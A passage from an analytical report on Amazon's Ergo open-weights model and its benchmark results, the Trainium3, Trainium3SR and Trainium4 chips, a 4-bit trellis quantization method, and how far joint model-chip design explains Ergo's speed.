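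| FrontierML | Machine learning | 24.5 | 29.6† | 53.5 | 57.5 | 42.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Professional work | 70.0† | 73.3† | 76.4† | 69.5† | 68.5† |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 | Professional work | 86.2 | 89.0 | 84.4 | 90.8 | 87.5 |
| Briefcase-AA 1.1 (Elo rating) | Professional work | 1615† | 1672† | 1783† | 1797† | 1570† |

Ergo scored 74.2 per cent on DeepSWE, ahead of both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but it trails Opus 5.5 by about 20 points on the harder AI SWE. Its DeepSWE lead is weak evidence that it has caught up with the best models, because that test no longer separates strong models well. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 scored 69.2 per cent on DeepSWE, only two points below GPT-6 Astra, while the same two models were more than 25 points apart on AI SWE.

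The gap is wider still on very long tasks, where Ergo completed 20.5 per cent and Fable 5.2 completed 72.6 per cent. Small differences in reliability at each step can produce a gap that large. If a job has 30 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish about 21 per cent of jobs, while one that does so 99 per cent of the time will finish about 74 per cent. Amazon advertises Ergo for carrying out long tasks alone, but customers should probably start with shorter ones.

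Ergo is also weak at science. Terminal-Bench Science consists of 70 research tasks that an agent does at the command line, according to Artificial Analysis. Ergo completed 21.3 per cent of them on the first attempt, compared with 67.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

Ergo did worst against its open rivals on GDPval-AA, where it came sixth of the eight open models. (Paul wrote that it came first, but Amazon's table contradicts this.) The low rank matters less than it seems, because fewer than three points separate the top six, and Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models in the table, scored below Ergo.

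### Amazon's tests and the public ones

Amazon says Ergo ranks first among American open-weights models on all seven coding benchmarks it reports, and first or second among all the open models it compared. Both claims match its table. But three of the seven benchmarks are Amazon's internal tests. Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of those and lost to it on eight of the nine public benchmarks. The exception was FrontierSWE v2, where Ergo led the next open model, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, by 1.3 points.

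Amazon argues that its internal tests are the most objective measure of how Ergo will perform for customers, because their data was not in the training set. This is a fair criticism of public tests, whose questions can end up in any developer's training data. That would help explain why several models, including Ergo, score well on DeepSWE but much worse on AI SWE.

Keeping the test tasks out of training doesn't make the comparison neutral. Ergo's developers work at Amazon and could have shaped the model, even unintentionally, around the kinds of software and requests that Amazon's engineers deal with. Moonshot couldn't do the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The internal results are therefore good evidence that Ergo suits work like Amazon's, but weaker evidence that it beats Kimi K3.1 Pro elsewhere. The results that count against Ergo are more convincing, since Amazon had no reason to design a test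 that would make its own model look worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

Amazon's claim to have overtaken the previous generation of closed models is better supported. Ergo beat both GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on eleven of the twelve benchmarks. On the twelfth, GDPval-AA, Opus 4.8 scored 0.3 points higher than Ergo.

### Faster by a third or by a half

On AI SWE, Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes per task and Kimi K3.1 Pro took 21.7. Amazon calls this 50 per cent faster, which is correct as a rate, since Ergo completes about 152 tasks in the time Kimi K3.1 Pro needs for 100. The average time per task is 34 per cent lower.

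Ergo cost an average of $1.41 and Kimi K3.1 Pro $1.58, a saving of about 11 per cent. Ergo also succeeded more often, so Amazon could have claimed a larger saving if these averages include failed attempts. Each successful task would then have cost about $2.16 with Ergo, 20 per cent less than the $2.70 with Kimi. These figures come from one of Amazon's internal tests, all of which favoured Ergo over Kimi, so customers with other kinds of work may save less or nothing.

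Some of the speed comes from how providers run the model. Bedrock produces more than 400 tokens a second, and a faster mode in limited preview reaches 2,200. Zheng also credits an add-on called DSpark with nearly tripling the speed of generation. DSpark drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together, which is faster than producing them one by one. A company that runs Ergo on other hardware can't count on matching Amazon's times. Amazon's comparison leaves out the closed models, so it doesn't show whether a cheap model that fails a third of the AI SWE tasks is better value than an expensive one that fails fewer.

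### Scores from outside Amazon

Two of the benchmarks in Amazon's table, AutomationBench-AA and Briefcase-AA, come from Artificial Analysis, and their scores are from independently run leaderboards. Ergo came second among the open models on both and beat GPT-6 Astra on both. AutomationBench-AA deserves more weight than DeepSWE because it does separate the generations of models, with GPT-5.5 more than 20 points behind GPT-6 Astra. On Briefcase-AA, Ergo's rating was 182 points below that of Opus 5.5. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means the stronger side wins about three comparisons in four.

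In late October, before Ergo's release, Artificial Analysis gave Opus 5.5 the top score on its Intelligence Index, 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro the best score of any open model, 46. Four of the index's tests, which make up 45 per cent of its weight, also appear in Amazon's table, and Ergo trails Kimi K3.1 Pro on all four. To reach 46, Ergo would have to beat Kimi on most of the rest of the index. The gap between the best open and best closed scores had by then grown from 3 points to 12.

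Ergo scored 1,108 for agent tasks in another outside ranking, the Agent Arena Index, placing fourth among open models and 32nd overall, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). It was the best American open model, as in Amazon's coding results, but it led Inkling 2 Small, from the startup Thinking Machines Lab, by only four points. Inkling 2 Small remained stronger in general chat. Ergo had beaten the same model by 14 points on Amazon's AI SWE test, so its lead looks much smaller in this outside ranking.

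### Reception, and the goal for 2027

The research firm Forrester said Ergo "doesn't leapfrog anyone". Ergo has not overtaken the leading closed models or, on the public tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Companies that resell and install AWS's products were more positive, though they have a commercial interest in its success. Sharan Gurunathan, vice president of innovation at one of them, Presidio, told Millward that the release confirmed where the market was going and that more people would now talk about open-weights models. Millward reported that such firms were looking at smaller models that customers could adapt, to control costs. Ergo is not a small model, with 1.1 trillion parameters, but its price may still appeal to them.

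In June, DeSantis hoped that Amazon would be part of discussions about leading models within a year. Ergo achieved that among open models in less than six months, but not yet among all models. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra all scored higher than Ergo on eight of the twelve benchmarks. Ergo beat one or two of them on each of the other four.

Amazon has made clear progress in programming, which was Nova 2 Pro's main weakness in December 2025. A year later, it has a model that programs better than Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous generation of models. Both companies will probably have released newer models by June 2027, so Amazon will need to improve faster than they do to meet DeSantis's goal.

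## How Amazon's chips work, from Nitro to Trainium4

Of Annapurna's three main lines of chips, Nitro and Graviton do the ordinary work of a cloud, while Trainium trains and runs AI models.

### Nitro and Graviton

Cloud companies divide each server among several customers. If the server's main processor has to keep those customers apart, carry their network traffic and control access to their data, the company has less processing time to sell. Amazon built Nitro to move these jobs onto separate hardware, and every EC2 virtual server now runs on it, according to *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026). Nitro also prevents unauthorized people, including Amazon employees, from accessing customers' data. The latest version, Nitro v7, gives one type of server up to 600 gigabits per second of network capacity.

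Graviton is the main processor in many of those servers. It runs websites, databases and other general software, and Amazon markets it on how much work it does per dollar. Amazon designs the processor itself, so it avoids paying another chip company's profit margin. The current generation is Graviton5.

A general-purpose processor can run a language model, but slowly. *Computed Permutation Trellis Coding* (Balın, 2026), an Annapurna paper on compressing models, reports how long several chips took to run the main calculations of a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each. A 96-core Graviton5 took 8.6 milliseconds per token and an Nvidia H100 GPU took 2.1. The gap would be larger in a busy data centre, because the test had only one user and left most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity idle.

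### Inside a Trainium chip

Balın describes the four engines in each core of a Trainium chip. The Tensor Engine multiplies large tables of numbers. The Vector Engine does calculations where each result depends on many numbers, such as adding up a row. The Scalar Engine applies a function to each number separately, and the GpSimd Engine runs programs for work that doesn't suit the other three.

Trainium3's Tensor Engine is a systolic array, a grid of 128 by 128 small calculating cells. The chip loads one weight into each cell and then streams other numbers through the grid. Each cell multiplies the passing number by its weight and adds the result to a running total, which moves on to the next cell. The chip can reuse each weight for every number that streams past, so the array is efficient when many tokens use the same weights and wasteful when only one does.

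Trainium keeps its data in two kinds of memory. Static random-access memory (SRAM) sits on the chip beside the engines and is very fast but small. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds the model in stacks of memory chips in the same package. An ordinary processor makes most decisions about moving data between memories automatically, but on Trainium software controls what to copy from HBM into SRAM and when, which gives programmers a lot of control and extra work.

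Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, a SemiAnalysis report, think the design works well. They point out that Nvidia's GPUs started as graphics chips and gained AI hardware gradually, whereas Annapurna designed Trainium for machine learning from the start. In their measurements, Trainium3 reached its full memory speed even when it moved data in small pieces, a result they could not reproduce on Nvidia's GPUs. Annapurna's engineers taught them the architecture and helped validate the experiments.

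| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic, per chip | About 1.3 petaflops | 2.52 petaflops |
| 16-bit arithmetic, per chip | 0.67 petaflops | 0.67 petaflops |
| High-bandwidth memory, per chip | 96 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth, per chip | 2.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s |
| Largest linked system | 64 chips | 144 chips |

A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. The AWS product page gives Trainium3's figure in teraflops, evidently by mistake, which makes it a thousand times too low. Trainium3's 8-bit figure is for MXFP8, a format in which small groups of numbers share a scale, while Trainium2's is for ordinary 8-bit floating-point numbers.

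Trainium3 doubled the speed of 8-bit arithmetic but did not speed up 16-bit arithmetic, according to *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025). A customer who trains a model with 16-bit numbers therefore gets more and faster memory, but no faster multiplication. Trainium3 converts 4-bit numbers to 8 bits before calculating, so it calculates no faster with them than with 8-bit numbers. Storing a model at 4 bits still saves space and reduces the time spent reading the model from memory.

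Most of the gain in memory speed came from faster memory parts. Both generations use four stacks of HBM, but Amazon switched from Samsung to SK Hynix and Micron, which raised the speed of each data connection from 5.7 to 9.6 gigabits per second. Each stack has 1,024 connections, so at the higher speed four stacks deliver about 4.9 terabytes per second.

Annapurna shares the design work with other companies. For Trainium3, it designed the logic, and the Taiwanese company Alchip did the physical layout and the package. TSMC manufactures the chip on one of its 3-nanometre processes. Patel and colleagues report that Marvell designed Trainium2 but lost the next contract because it took too long. They also say Amazon puts heavy pressure on its suppliers and judges its hardware mainly by performance relative to total cost of ownership.

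### Linking the chips

A model like Ergo is too big for any one chip. Its smallest version takes up 626 gigabytes, so it needs at least five Trainium3 chips just to hold the weights, and in practice it runs on many more. The chips have to exchange results at every layer of the model, so the links between them are nearly as important as the chips.

Trainium2 systems join 64 chips in a torus, a four-by-four-by-four grid whose edges wrap around so that each chip connects to six neighbours. This is cheap because it needs no switches, but a message to a distant chip has to pass through others, taking up to six hops. That suits mixture-of-experts models poorly, because the router may send a token to experts on any of the chips and the destinations change with every token.

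For Trainium3, Amazon added switches that connect every chip in a system to every other. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* lists mixture-of-experts models among the workloads these links were designed for. Each chip has 144 active lanes running at 64 gigabits per second, or about 1.2 terabytes per second in total in each direction. The chip reads its own memory about four times as fast, so software still has to avoid moving data between chips when it can.

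Amazon sells the result as an UltraServer, in sizes of 64 or 144 chips. The larger has 362 petaflops of 8-bit computing, about 20.7 terabytes of memory and 706 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. These maximums are the figures for one chip multiplied by 144, so they ignore any time lost on the links. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) puts the new system's computing power at up to 4.4 times that of a Trainium2 UltraServer. Slightly more than half of that gain comes from having 2.25 times as many chips, and the rest from faster chips.

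Patel and colleagues expected most of the Trainium3 chips delivered in 2026 to go into the smaller system rather than the 144-chip one featured in Amazon's headlines. The smaller system has about 161 petaflops of compute and is air-cooled, so Amazon can put it in data centres that lack liquid cooling.

Amazon also designed the systems to be easy to repair. Some versions have a spare switch tray, which lets technicians replace a broken tray while the system keeps running. On Nvidia's comparable racks, operators first have to move all the work elsewhere. Patel and colleagues think the designs differ because Amazon has to maintain its machines for years, while Nvidia mostly sells its own.

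### Neuron

Hardware like this needs software that turns a researcher's program into instructions for the engines. Amazon's is called Neuron. Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA, is much older, and millions of developers outside Nvidia have written programs and tools for it. Patel and colleagues argue that these developers do more than Nvidia's own engineers to keep customers from leaving.

For a long time Neuron mainly suited experts. Anthropic wrote its own low-level programs for Trainium, and Amazon used a private version of vLLM to serve models on Bedrock. When Trainium3 launched, Neuron let programmers address the chip's cores singly or in pairs, which these experts like. Most researchers would rather treat the whole chip as one device, and Amazon didn't plan to support that until mid-2026. But it announced that it would publish much of Neuron's source code, starting with a new version of PyTorch,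 the toolkit that most AI researchers use.

Ten months later Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, described a couple of weeks working on Trainium3 racks. PyTorch now ran without the special commands that Trainium had once required. They ran into a couple of bugs and called the experience great, but judged Neuron "nowhere close to the maturity" of CUDA.

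They also explained why Trainium had succeeded sooner at inference than at research. A company that serves a finished model can spend weeks tuning the software for it, because the model's design rarely changes. Researchers try many designs, and each may need an operation that Neuron doesn't yet support or runs badly. An in-house research team like FMR should be affected by this problem more than most of Amazon's customers.

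### Prefill and decode

A language model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt and fills the KV cache with data about it. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and it can't start a token until it has finished the one before.

Both stages use the same weights, but they strain different parts of the chip. Trainium3 can do about 514 calculations in the time it takes to read one byte from HBM (2.52 petaflops divided by 4.9 terabytes per second). An 8-bit weight takes up one byte, and the chip does two calculations with it for each token, a multiplication and an addition. If the chip reads a weight and uses it for only one token, it does 2 calculations in the time it could have done 514, leaving more than 99 per cent of its arithmetic capacity unused.

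Computation and reading weights from memory take equal time when the chip uses each weight for about 257 tokens. Prefill can far exceed that number because a prompt may have thousands of tokens and the chip can process them together, so computation limits its speed. Decode for one user processes one token at a time, so it is limited by how fast the chip can read weights from memory.

Operators work around this by decoding for many users at once. A mixture of experts makes that harder. Ergo sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so an average expert gets one token in 32, and a server would need more than 8,000 tokens in progress to reach the same balance. Batching users this way doesn't help with the KV cache, because each user has a different one.

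Serving more users at once doesn't make any one of them wait less, either. If a model uses 50 billion parameters per token, a little fewer than Ergo, and stores them at 4 bits, the chip has to read 25 gigabytes for each token. That takes Trainium3 about 5 milliseconds, which limits each user to roughly 200 tokens a second. Spreading the model over more chips raises the limit because they can all read at once, but the time they spend exchanging results then starts to matter.

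A chip's headline petaflops are therefore a poor guide to how fast it will produce text. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, makes the same point and compares chips by their memory and links as well as arithmetic.

### Trainium3 against Nvidia's GB300

Trainium3 got its first prominent outside test in November 2026, a year after its launch. The test was AgentX, the newest part of InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public set of inference benchmarks. AgentX replays recordings of real programming agents. According to Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*, the recordings came from 393 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code. The median request had about 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output.

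*AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the test used GLM-5.2/5.3, an open mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters, run at 4-bit precision with vLLM. Amazon's entry appears to have been the 64-chip, air-cooled system, because Chen and colleagues label it with that system's codename. The main rival was Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which links 72 GPUs.

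An operator can serve many users slowly and cheaply or a few users quickly at a higher cost, so AgentX tests each system at different settings and produces a curve instead of a single score. The curve shows how much work the system does per dollar at each speed at which users receive tokens. Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 beat every other chip except Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin at every point on the curve.

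The size of Trainium3's lead is less clear. EconoTimes reports a lead of 4 per cent over the GB300, but also "up to" 2.28 times as much performance per dollar. Both figures can be right if the lead varies along the curve and 2.28 times is its maximum. A company that wants a speed where the lead is small would then save almost nothing by choosing Trainium3.

The GB300 had a shorter time to first token. That wait depends heavily on prefill, the stage where computation matters most. I would expect Trainium3 to be at a disadvantage there because, unlike Nvidia's chip, it doesn't multiply 4-bit numbers faster than 8-bit ones. The delay recurs when agents run, because each of their many calls begins with another prefill, though a server can skip the parts of the prompt it has already processed.

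SemiAnalysis designed the test, but Amazon prepared the Trainium3 results and submitted them on 25 November. This is normal for hardware benchmarks, but it means that experts had tuned the system, and an ordinary customer might get worse results. The dollar figures in the test estimate the cost of owning and running the hardware, not the price a customer pays. The test uses $1.05 per chip for Trainium3, which must be an hourly rate. The result is good evidence that Amazon can produce tokens cheaply on its own chips, but customers benefit only if Amazon passes the saving on.

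Amazon's win over Nvidia's GB300 also matters less because the GB300 belongs to Nvidia's previous generation, and most of Trainium3's remaining life will overlap with the new one, Vera Rubin.

### Trainium3SR: a separate chip for decode

Prefill needs computation and decode needs memory speed, so one chip can't be ideal for both. Trainium3SR, a system AWS announced on 1 December 2026, divides the work between two chips. An ordinary Trainium3 does the prefill, and a second chip, which keeps its data in SRAM instead of HBM, does the decode. According to Dotson and EconoTimes' *AWS Previews Trainium3SR System* (2026), Amazon developed the second chip itself.

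The new chip's memory is 58 times faster, according to LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026). If the comparison is with the HBM on one Trainium3, that is about 280 terabytes per second. Much of the difference is due to distance, because data in HBM has to travel between chips through a limited number of connections, while data in SRAM is already next to the circuits that need it.

By Amazon's figures, Ergo goes from 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone to a peak of 2,200, which is five and a half times as fast, not 58 times. A smaller gain is to be expected when only part of a job gets faster. If reading memory had taken five-sixths of the time, for instance, making it 58 times faster would speed up the whole job by about five and a half times. The remaining time goes on work such as arithmetic and passing results between chips.

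SRAM typically uses six transistors to store a bit, where HBM uses one transistor and a capacitor, so much less data fits on a piece of silicon. If each of the new chips held 1 gigabyte, Amazon would need at least 626 of them to hold the smallest version of Ergo, compared with five Trainium3 chips. Each user also needs a KV cache, which for Ergo takes about 4.7 gigabytes in a conversation of 142,000 tokens, the median in AgentX.

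Fast tokens likely cost Amazon more to produce, because generating them uses many chips to serve relatively few people. That probably explains why AWS has offered Trainium3SR only in a limited preview, with more capacity to follow over the next few months.

Splitting the stages also prevents one user's long prompt from holding up other users' answers, as can happen when one chip does both. Amazon can vary the proportion of each kind of chip to suit the work. But the system has to send every finished KV cache from one chip to the other.

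The faster system saves more time for agents that write more. A 444-token response takes 1.1 seconds at 400 tokens a second and 0.2 seconds at 2,200, a saving of about 0.9 seconds per call, or a minute and a half over 100 calls. Agents that write long programs or reason at length would save much more. The wait for the first token, the one measure on which Trainium3 lost to the GB300, stays about the same because Trainium3 still does the prefill.

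### Trainium4's targets

Amazon plans to launch Trainium4 in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026). When it announced the chip in December 2025, it promised at least six times the computing performance of Trainium3. A year later it raised that to ten times. The table gives both sets of targets, with the December 2025 figures from Introl's *Amazon Trainium and Inferentia* and the new ones from AWS. The amounts in brackets come from multiplying Trainium3's figures by the targets.

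| Per chip | Trainium3 | Trainium4, as of December 2025 | Trainium4, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic | 2.52 petaflops | 6 times (15) | 10 times (25) |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 2.52 petaflops | 3 times (7.6) | 5 times (12.6) |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 0.67 petaflops | Not listed | 9 times (6.0) |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.9 TB/s | 4 times (20 TB/s) | 5 times (25 TB/s) |
| Memory | 144 GB | 2 times (288 GB), by SemiAnalysis's estimate | 2 times (288 GB) |

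The tenfold figure applies only to 4-bit arithmetic. It is so large partly because Trainium3 is no faster at 4 bits than at 8, while Trainium4 will be twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8. The gain at 16 bits also looks large because Amazon didn't improve 16-bit speed between Trainium2 and Trainium3. At 8 bits, the fairest comparison, Trainium4 should be five times as fast as Trainium3.

Decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which will also be five times that of Trainium3. A service that spends most of its time generating text should run about five times as fast if nothing else limits it. Memory capacity will only double, so a model that needs five Trainium3 chips for its weights will still need three Trainium4 chips.

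Some of the improvement since 2025 came from AI agents, which optimized one key circuit in less than a week and made it 30 per cent more energy-efficient. That helped to raise the target from six to ten. These details come from Le Fil IA's *AWS présente Trainium4* (2026), an automated summary of a post by Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect. The summary also reports that a single system will be able to link more than 1,000 chips, about seven times as many as now.

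Amazon is also preparing Trainium4 to work with NVLink Fusion, a version of Nvidia's links that would let customers combine Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs in one cluster. Patel and colleagues expected two versions of Trainium4, one with Nvidia's links and one with an open standard called UALink, and thought the Nvidia version might come later.

These are all targets for a chip that nobody outside Amazon has tested. Amazon has raised its targets once and has not lowered them, which is mildly encouraging.

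### More precision from four bits

At 4 bits, each weight takes a quarter of the memory it needs at 16 bits, and the chip can read it four times as fast. But 4 bits can encode only 16 levels, so software has to round every weight to one of them, and the rounding errors make the model worse. Trainium4 has a circuit for a method that makes these errors much smaller. In *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI*, Diamant (2026) puts the method's precision at 98 per cent of the theoretical limit.

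That limit is known for numbers that follow a bell curve, as weights nearly do once a standard mathematical step has mixed them together before rounding. The usual measure of error is the average squared difference between the original and rounded numbers, divided by the variance of the originals. With the best possible choice of 16 levels, the error is about 0.0095. Information theory proves that no 4-bit method can get below 4⁻⁴, or about 0.0039, so even the best rounding leaves nearly two and a half times the minimum error.

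No choice of levels can close that gap as long as each number is rounded alone, so a method has to encode many numbers together. Balın's method, computed permutation trellis coding, still stores 4 bits per number, but the chip decodes each number from a 16-bit window that also includes the codes of three neighbours. The same 4-bit code can therefore stand for different values depending on its neighbours. Before storing the weights, software searches for the sequence of codes whose decoded values are closest overall to the originals. It may choose a slightly less accurate value for one number to make better values available for the next few.

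The difficulty is to turn 65,536 possible windows into values without a huge lookup table, since the chip would need that table right beside its arithmetic circuits. An earlier method used one of 128 kibibytes. Balın's circuit works as follows:

1. It multiplies the 16-bit window by two fixed numbers and keeps the lowest 16 bits of each product.
2. It takes the top six of those bits from each, which gives two numbers between 0 and 63.
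3. It adds them and uses the sum, between 0 and 126, to pick a value from a small table.

The table has 127 entries but takes only 64 bytes, because the upper half mirrors the lower half with the signs reversed. The third step adds two numbers, so the circuit picks the middle of the table often and the ends rarely, just as two dice come to 7 far more often than to 2 or 12. The ends can therefore hold the extreme values, which are rare in a bell curve.

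Balın scores each method in effective bits, defined as −log₄(error). Ideally, each extra bit of precision cuts the error to a quarter, so an ideal 4-bit method scores 4.

| 4-bit method | Error, as a share of variance | Effective bits | Share of 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 4-bit floating point (FP4) | 0.0127 | 3.15 | 79% |
| Best 16 levels | 0.0095 | 3.36 | 84% |
| Trainium4's coding | 0.0043 | 3.93 | 98% |
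| Theoretical limit | 0.0039 | 4.00 | 100% |

Diamant's 98 per cent matches 3.93 divided by 4, so it is a percentage of bits. The error is about 10 per cent above the minimum, not within 2 per cent of it. On the same scale, even plain rounding to the best 16 levels gets 84 per cent, so the percentages make the methods look more alike than they are. The new method has much less error than the older ones, about a third as much as FP4.

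The effect on a real model is harder to see. Balın compressed two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and tested them on ordinary question-answering benchmarks. At 4 bits, the smaller model scored 71.3 per cent and the larger one 76.9, compared with 71.4 and 77.1 at full precision. But rival trellis methods did about equally well on these benchmarks. Balın's method clearly led them only on KL divergence, which measures how far a compressed model's probabilities drift from the original's. None of these model tests included FP4, the format that customers would be replacing.

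Customers could also use the method at 3 bits, which would make decode up to a third faster than at 4. Le Fil IA's summary describes the quality at 3 bits as close to that of today's 4-bit formats. Balın's figures suggest the quality would be slightly lower, at 2.94 effective bits compared with 3.15 for FP4. The smaller Llama model scored 70.5 per cent at 3 bits, which many customers would accept for the extra speed.

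Other chips can run the method in software, but more slowly. An H100 reached only 62 per cent of the speed it achieves with ordinary 4-bit integers, because the extra steps kept its arithmetic units busy. Trainium4 decodes at its full 4-bit speed, and the decoding circuit takes up a negligible part of the array's area. Amazon has finished the design and is ready to produce it.

Encoding takes much longer than decoding because of the search. In a simulation, one Trainium4 chip encoded 69 million weights a second. At that rate, a model of Ergo's size would take about four and a half hours. The delay hardly matters for weights, which a company encodes once and reads billions of times, but it matters more for the KV cache, which changes with every token. According to Le Fil IA, the method can shrink the cache by a factor of 3.5, so longer conversations fit in the same memory. A faster version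 of the search handles 4.6 billion values a second and still reaches 3.84 effective bits. That may be good enough, but Balın left tests on the cache to future work. He also left out mixtures of experts, the design Ergo uses.

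## What designing models and chips together has achieved

Jassy expected the reorganization to help Amazon optimize its models, chips and cloud software together. Amazon had already done some of this for years, so the question is what the new group has added.

### How joint design works

Model researchers know which operations their models use most, and how few bits they can store each number in before the answers get worse. With that information, chip designers can build circuits for those operations and leave out circuits that nobody will use. The designers can also tell researchers what a chip does efficiently. Two models may be equally accurate while one costs half as much to run because it moves less data. Measurements from real use show where the current chip loses time, and the designers can fix that in the next one.

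DeSantis described Amazon's chip design process on 16 September 2026 at the AI Infra Summit, in a conversation with Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis. *Inside a decade of Amazon chip design, built workload by workload* (Amazon, 2026) reports that he preferred data from real workloads to microbenchmarks (small tests of single operations). For Graviton, the chip team used years of records from Amazon's web services and databases. Amazon's first AI chip, Inferentia, suited the models of 2018 to 2021, but large language models had different requirements. DeSantis said the team learned about these requirements from "leading AI customers" and from more research inside Amazon, and that this shaped Trainium2, Trainium3 and the plans for Trainium4.

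Trainium also has a built-in profiler, which records in detail what the chip is doing during customers' work without disturbing it. AWS uses these records to train models, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a report from re:Invent by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. The model rewrites a program to make it run faster, and software scores each attempt by its running time. The model also gets the profiler's records, so it can learn why one attempt was faster than another. A model that writes good Trainium programs could help Amazon a lot by narrowing the gap between Trainium's software and Nvidia's, which is much more mature.

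DeSantis told Patel that he expected more chips suited to particular kinds of work, but not "a chip for every workload".

### Ergo at 400 tokens a second

Amazon's main example is Ergo's speed of more than 400 tokens a second on Trainium3. Calculating how much data the chips have to read for each token helps in judging that figure.

The 4-bit version of Ergo stores 1.1 trillion parameters in 626 gigabytes, an average of about 0.57 bytes per parameter. Each token uses 55 billion parameters, or about 31 gigabytes at that average. Producing one token at a time for one user would require reading about 12.5 terabytes a second at 400 tokens a second, and about 69 terabytes a second at 2,200.

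These figures are probably too low, because Amazon stores only the routed experts at 4 bits. Zheng reports that attention and the shared experts stay at 16 bits, and the output table, which turns the last layer's numbers into a score for each possible token, at 32 bits. Those parts are a small share of the whole model, but the model uses all of them for every token.

| Part of Ergo | Parameters used per token | Bits per parameter | Data read per token |
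|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 33.8 billion | Just over 4 | 18 GB |
| Attention | 9.7 billion | 16 | 19 GB |
| Shared experts | 8.5 billion | 16 | 17 GB |
| Output table | 2.1 billion | 32 | 9 GB |
| Total, without the first layer's feed-forward network | 54.1 billion | | 63 GB |

If Amazon runs the published files unchanged, serving one user requires reading about 25 terabytes a second at the standard speed and 139 at the faster one. The standard-speed requirement is modest for this hardware. The model fits on as few as five Trainium3 chips, which together can read almost 25 terabytes a second, and a 64-chip system can read about 314.

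Serving many users at that speed is much harder. If 64 people used the system at once and the router picked experts at random, their tokens would need about 87 per cent of the experts in each layer, so the system would read about 545 gigabytes on every pass through the model. That is only 8.5 gigabytes per token, because the users share most of the reading, but 400 passes a second would take 218 terabytes a second, about 70 per cent of the system's maximum. If each user also had 142,000 tokens of context, a typical amount for a programming agent, reading their KV caches would bring the total to about 337 terabytes a second, more than the system can deliver.

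Speculative decoding, the technique behind Ergo's add-on DSpark, avoids the problem by letting the large model check several guessed tokens in one pass. This preserves the large model's normal output behaviour (vLLM, 2026). If each pass yields three tokens, roughly in line with the speedup Zheng reports, 64 users need about 133 passes a second instead of 400. The system could then read every expert and every cache on each pass while using only about 122 terabytes a second.

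The gain depends on how often the guesses are right. In vLLM's tests on AMD chips, the gain varied with the model and the kind of work, so Ergo's speed may vary too. Amazon's cost to produce a token depends largely on how many users share each system.

### Similar speeds on Nvidia's chips

Other developers' models reach nearly the same speed on Nvidia hardware. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token. This suggests roughly 50 billion active parameters, close to Ergo's 55 billion. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the model ran at 118 tokens a second for one user without speculative decoding and at up to 370 with DSpark. vLLM also reports that Inkling, a trillion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab, reached up to 380 tokens a second on Nvidia's GB200.

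These are peak results, while Amazon's figure describes a service that customers can buy. A company selling access to Kimi might run it more slowly to serve more users on each machine. So Amazon's claim that Ergo is twice as fast as comparable models, reported in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026), may be true of the services on sale. But Moonshot AI, the vLLM project and Nvidia, which have no common management, got within about 8 per cent of 400 tokens a second on the day Kimi K3 came out.

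Much of any model's speed comes from software that engineers write after the model is designed. On 24 Nvidia B300 GPUs, vLLM's engineers cut the average time per token for GLM-5.2 from 40 milliseconds to 17. Amazon could do the same kind of work on Trainium for a model it had no part in designing. Trainium3's best outside result, its win over Nvidia's GB300 in AgentX, came with a GLM model.

### Ergo at 2,200 tokens a second

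Ergo reaches 2,200 tokens a second on Trainium3SR, far faster than any result on ordinary Nvidia GPUs. Trainium3SR adds a second chip with its memory beside its arithmetic circuits. Reaching that speed for one user would require reading about 139 terabytes a second from memory, less than half of what a 64-chip Trainium3 system can read, so memory bandwidth alone doesn't explain why Amazon needed a new chip.

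Delay is the more likely reason. At 2,200 tokens a second, the system has about 455 microseconds for each token, or about 7 for each of Ergo's 64 layers. If speculative decoding yields three tokens per pass, each layer gets about 21 microseconds. In that time the chips have to run attention, send the data to the right experts, do the calculations and collect the results. A delay of a few microseconds in fetching or passing on data hardly matters at 400 tokens a second, but at 2,200 it uses up much of the time available. Keeping the data beside the circuits removes some of that delay.

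AWS presented Ergo and Trainium3SR as designed together. But AWS also showed the system producing thousands of tokens a second with several models, according to Zhidongxi. DeSantis said in his re:Invent keynote that Amazon would optimize partners' models for it. If other companies' models run about as fast, most of the speed comes from the chip rather than from designing the model for it. A model designed for Trainium3SR might, for instance, have fewer and wider layers so that the chips exchange results less often.

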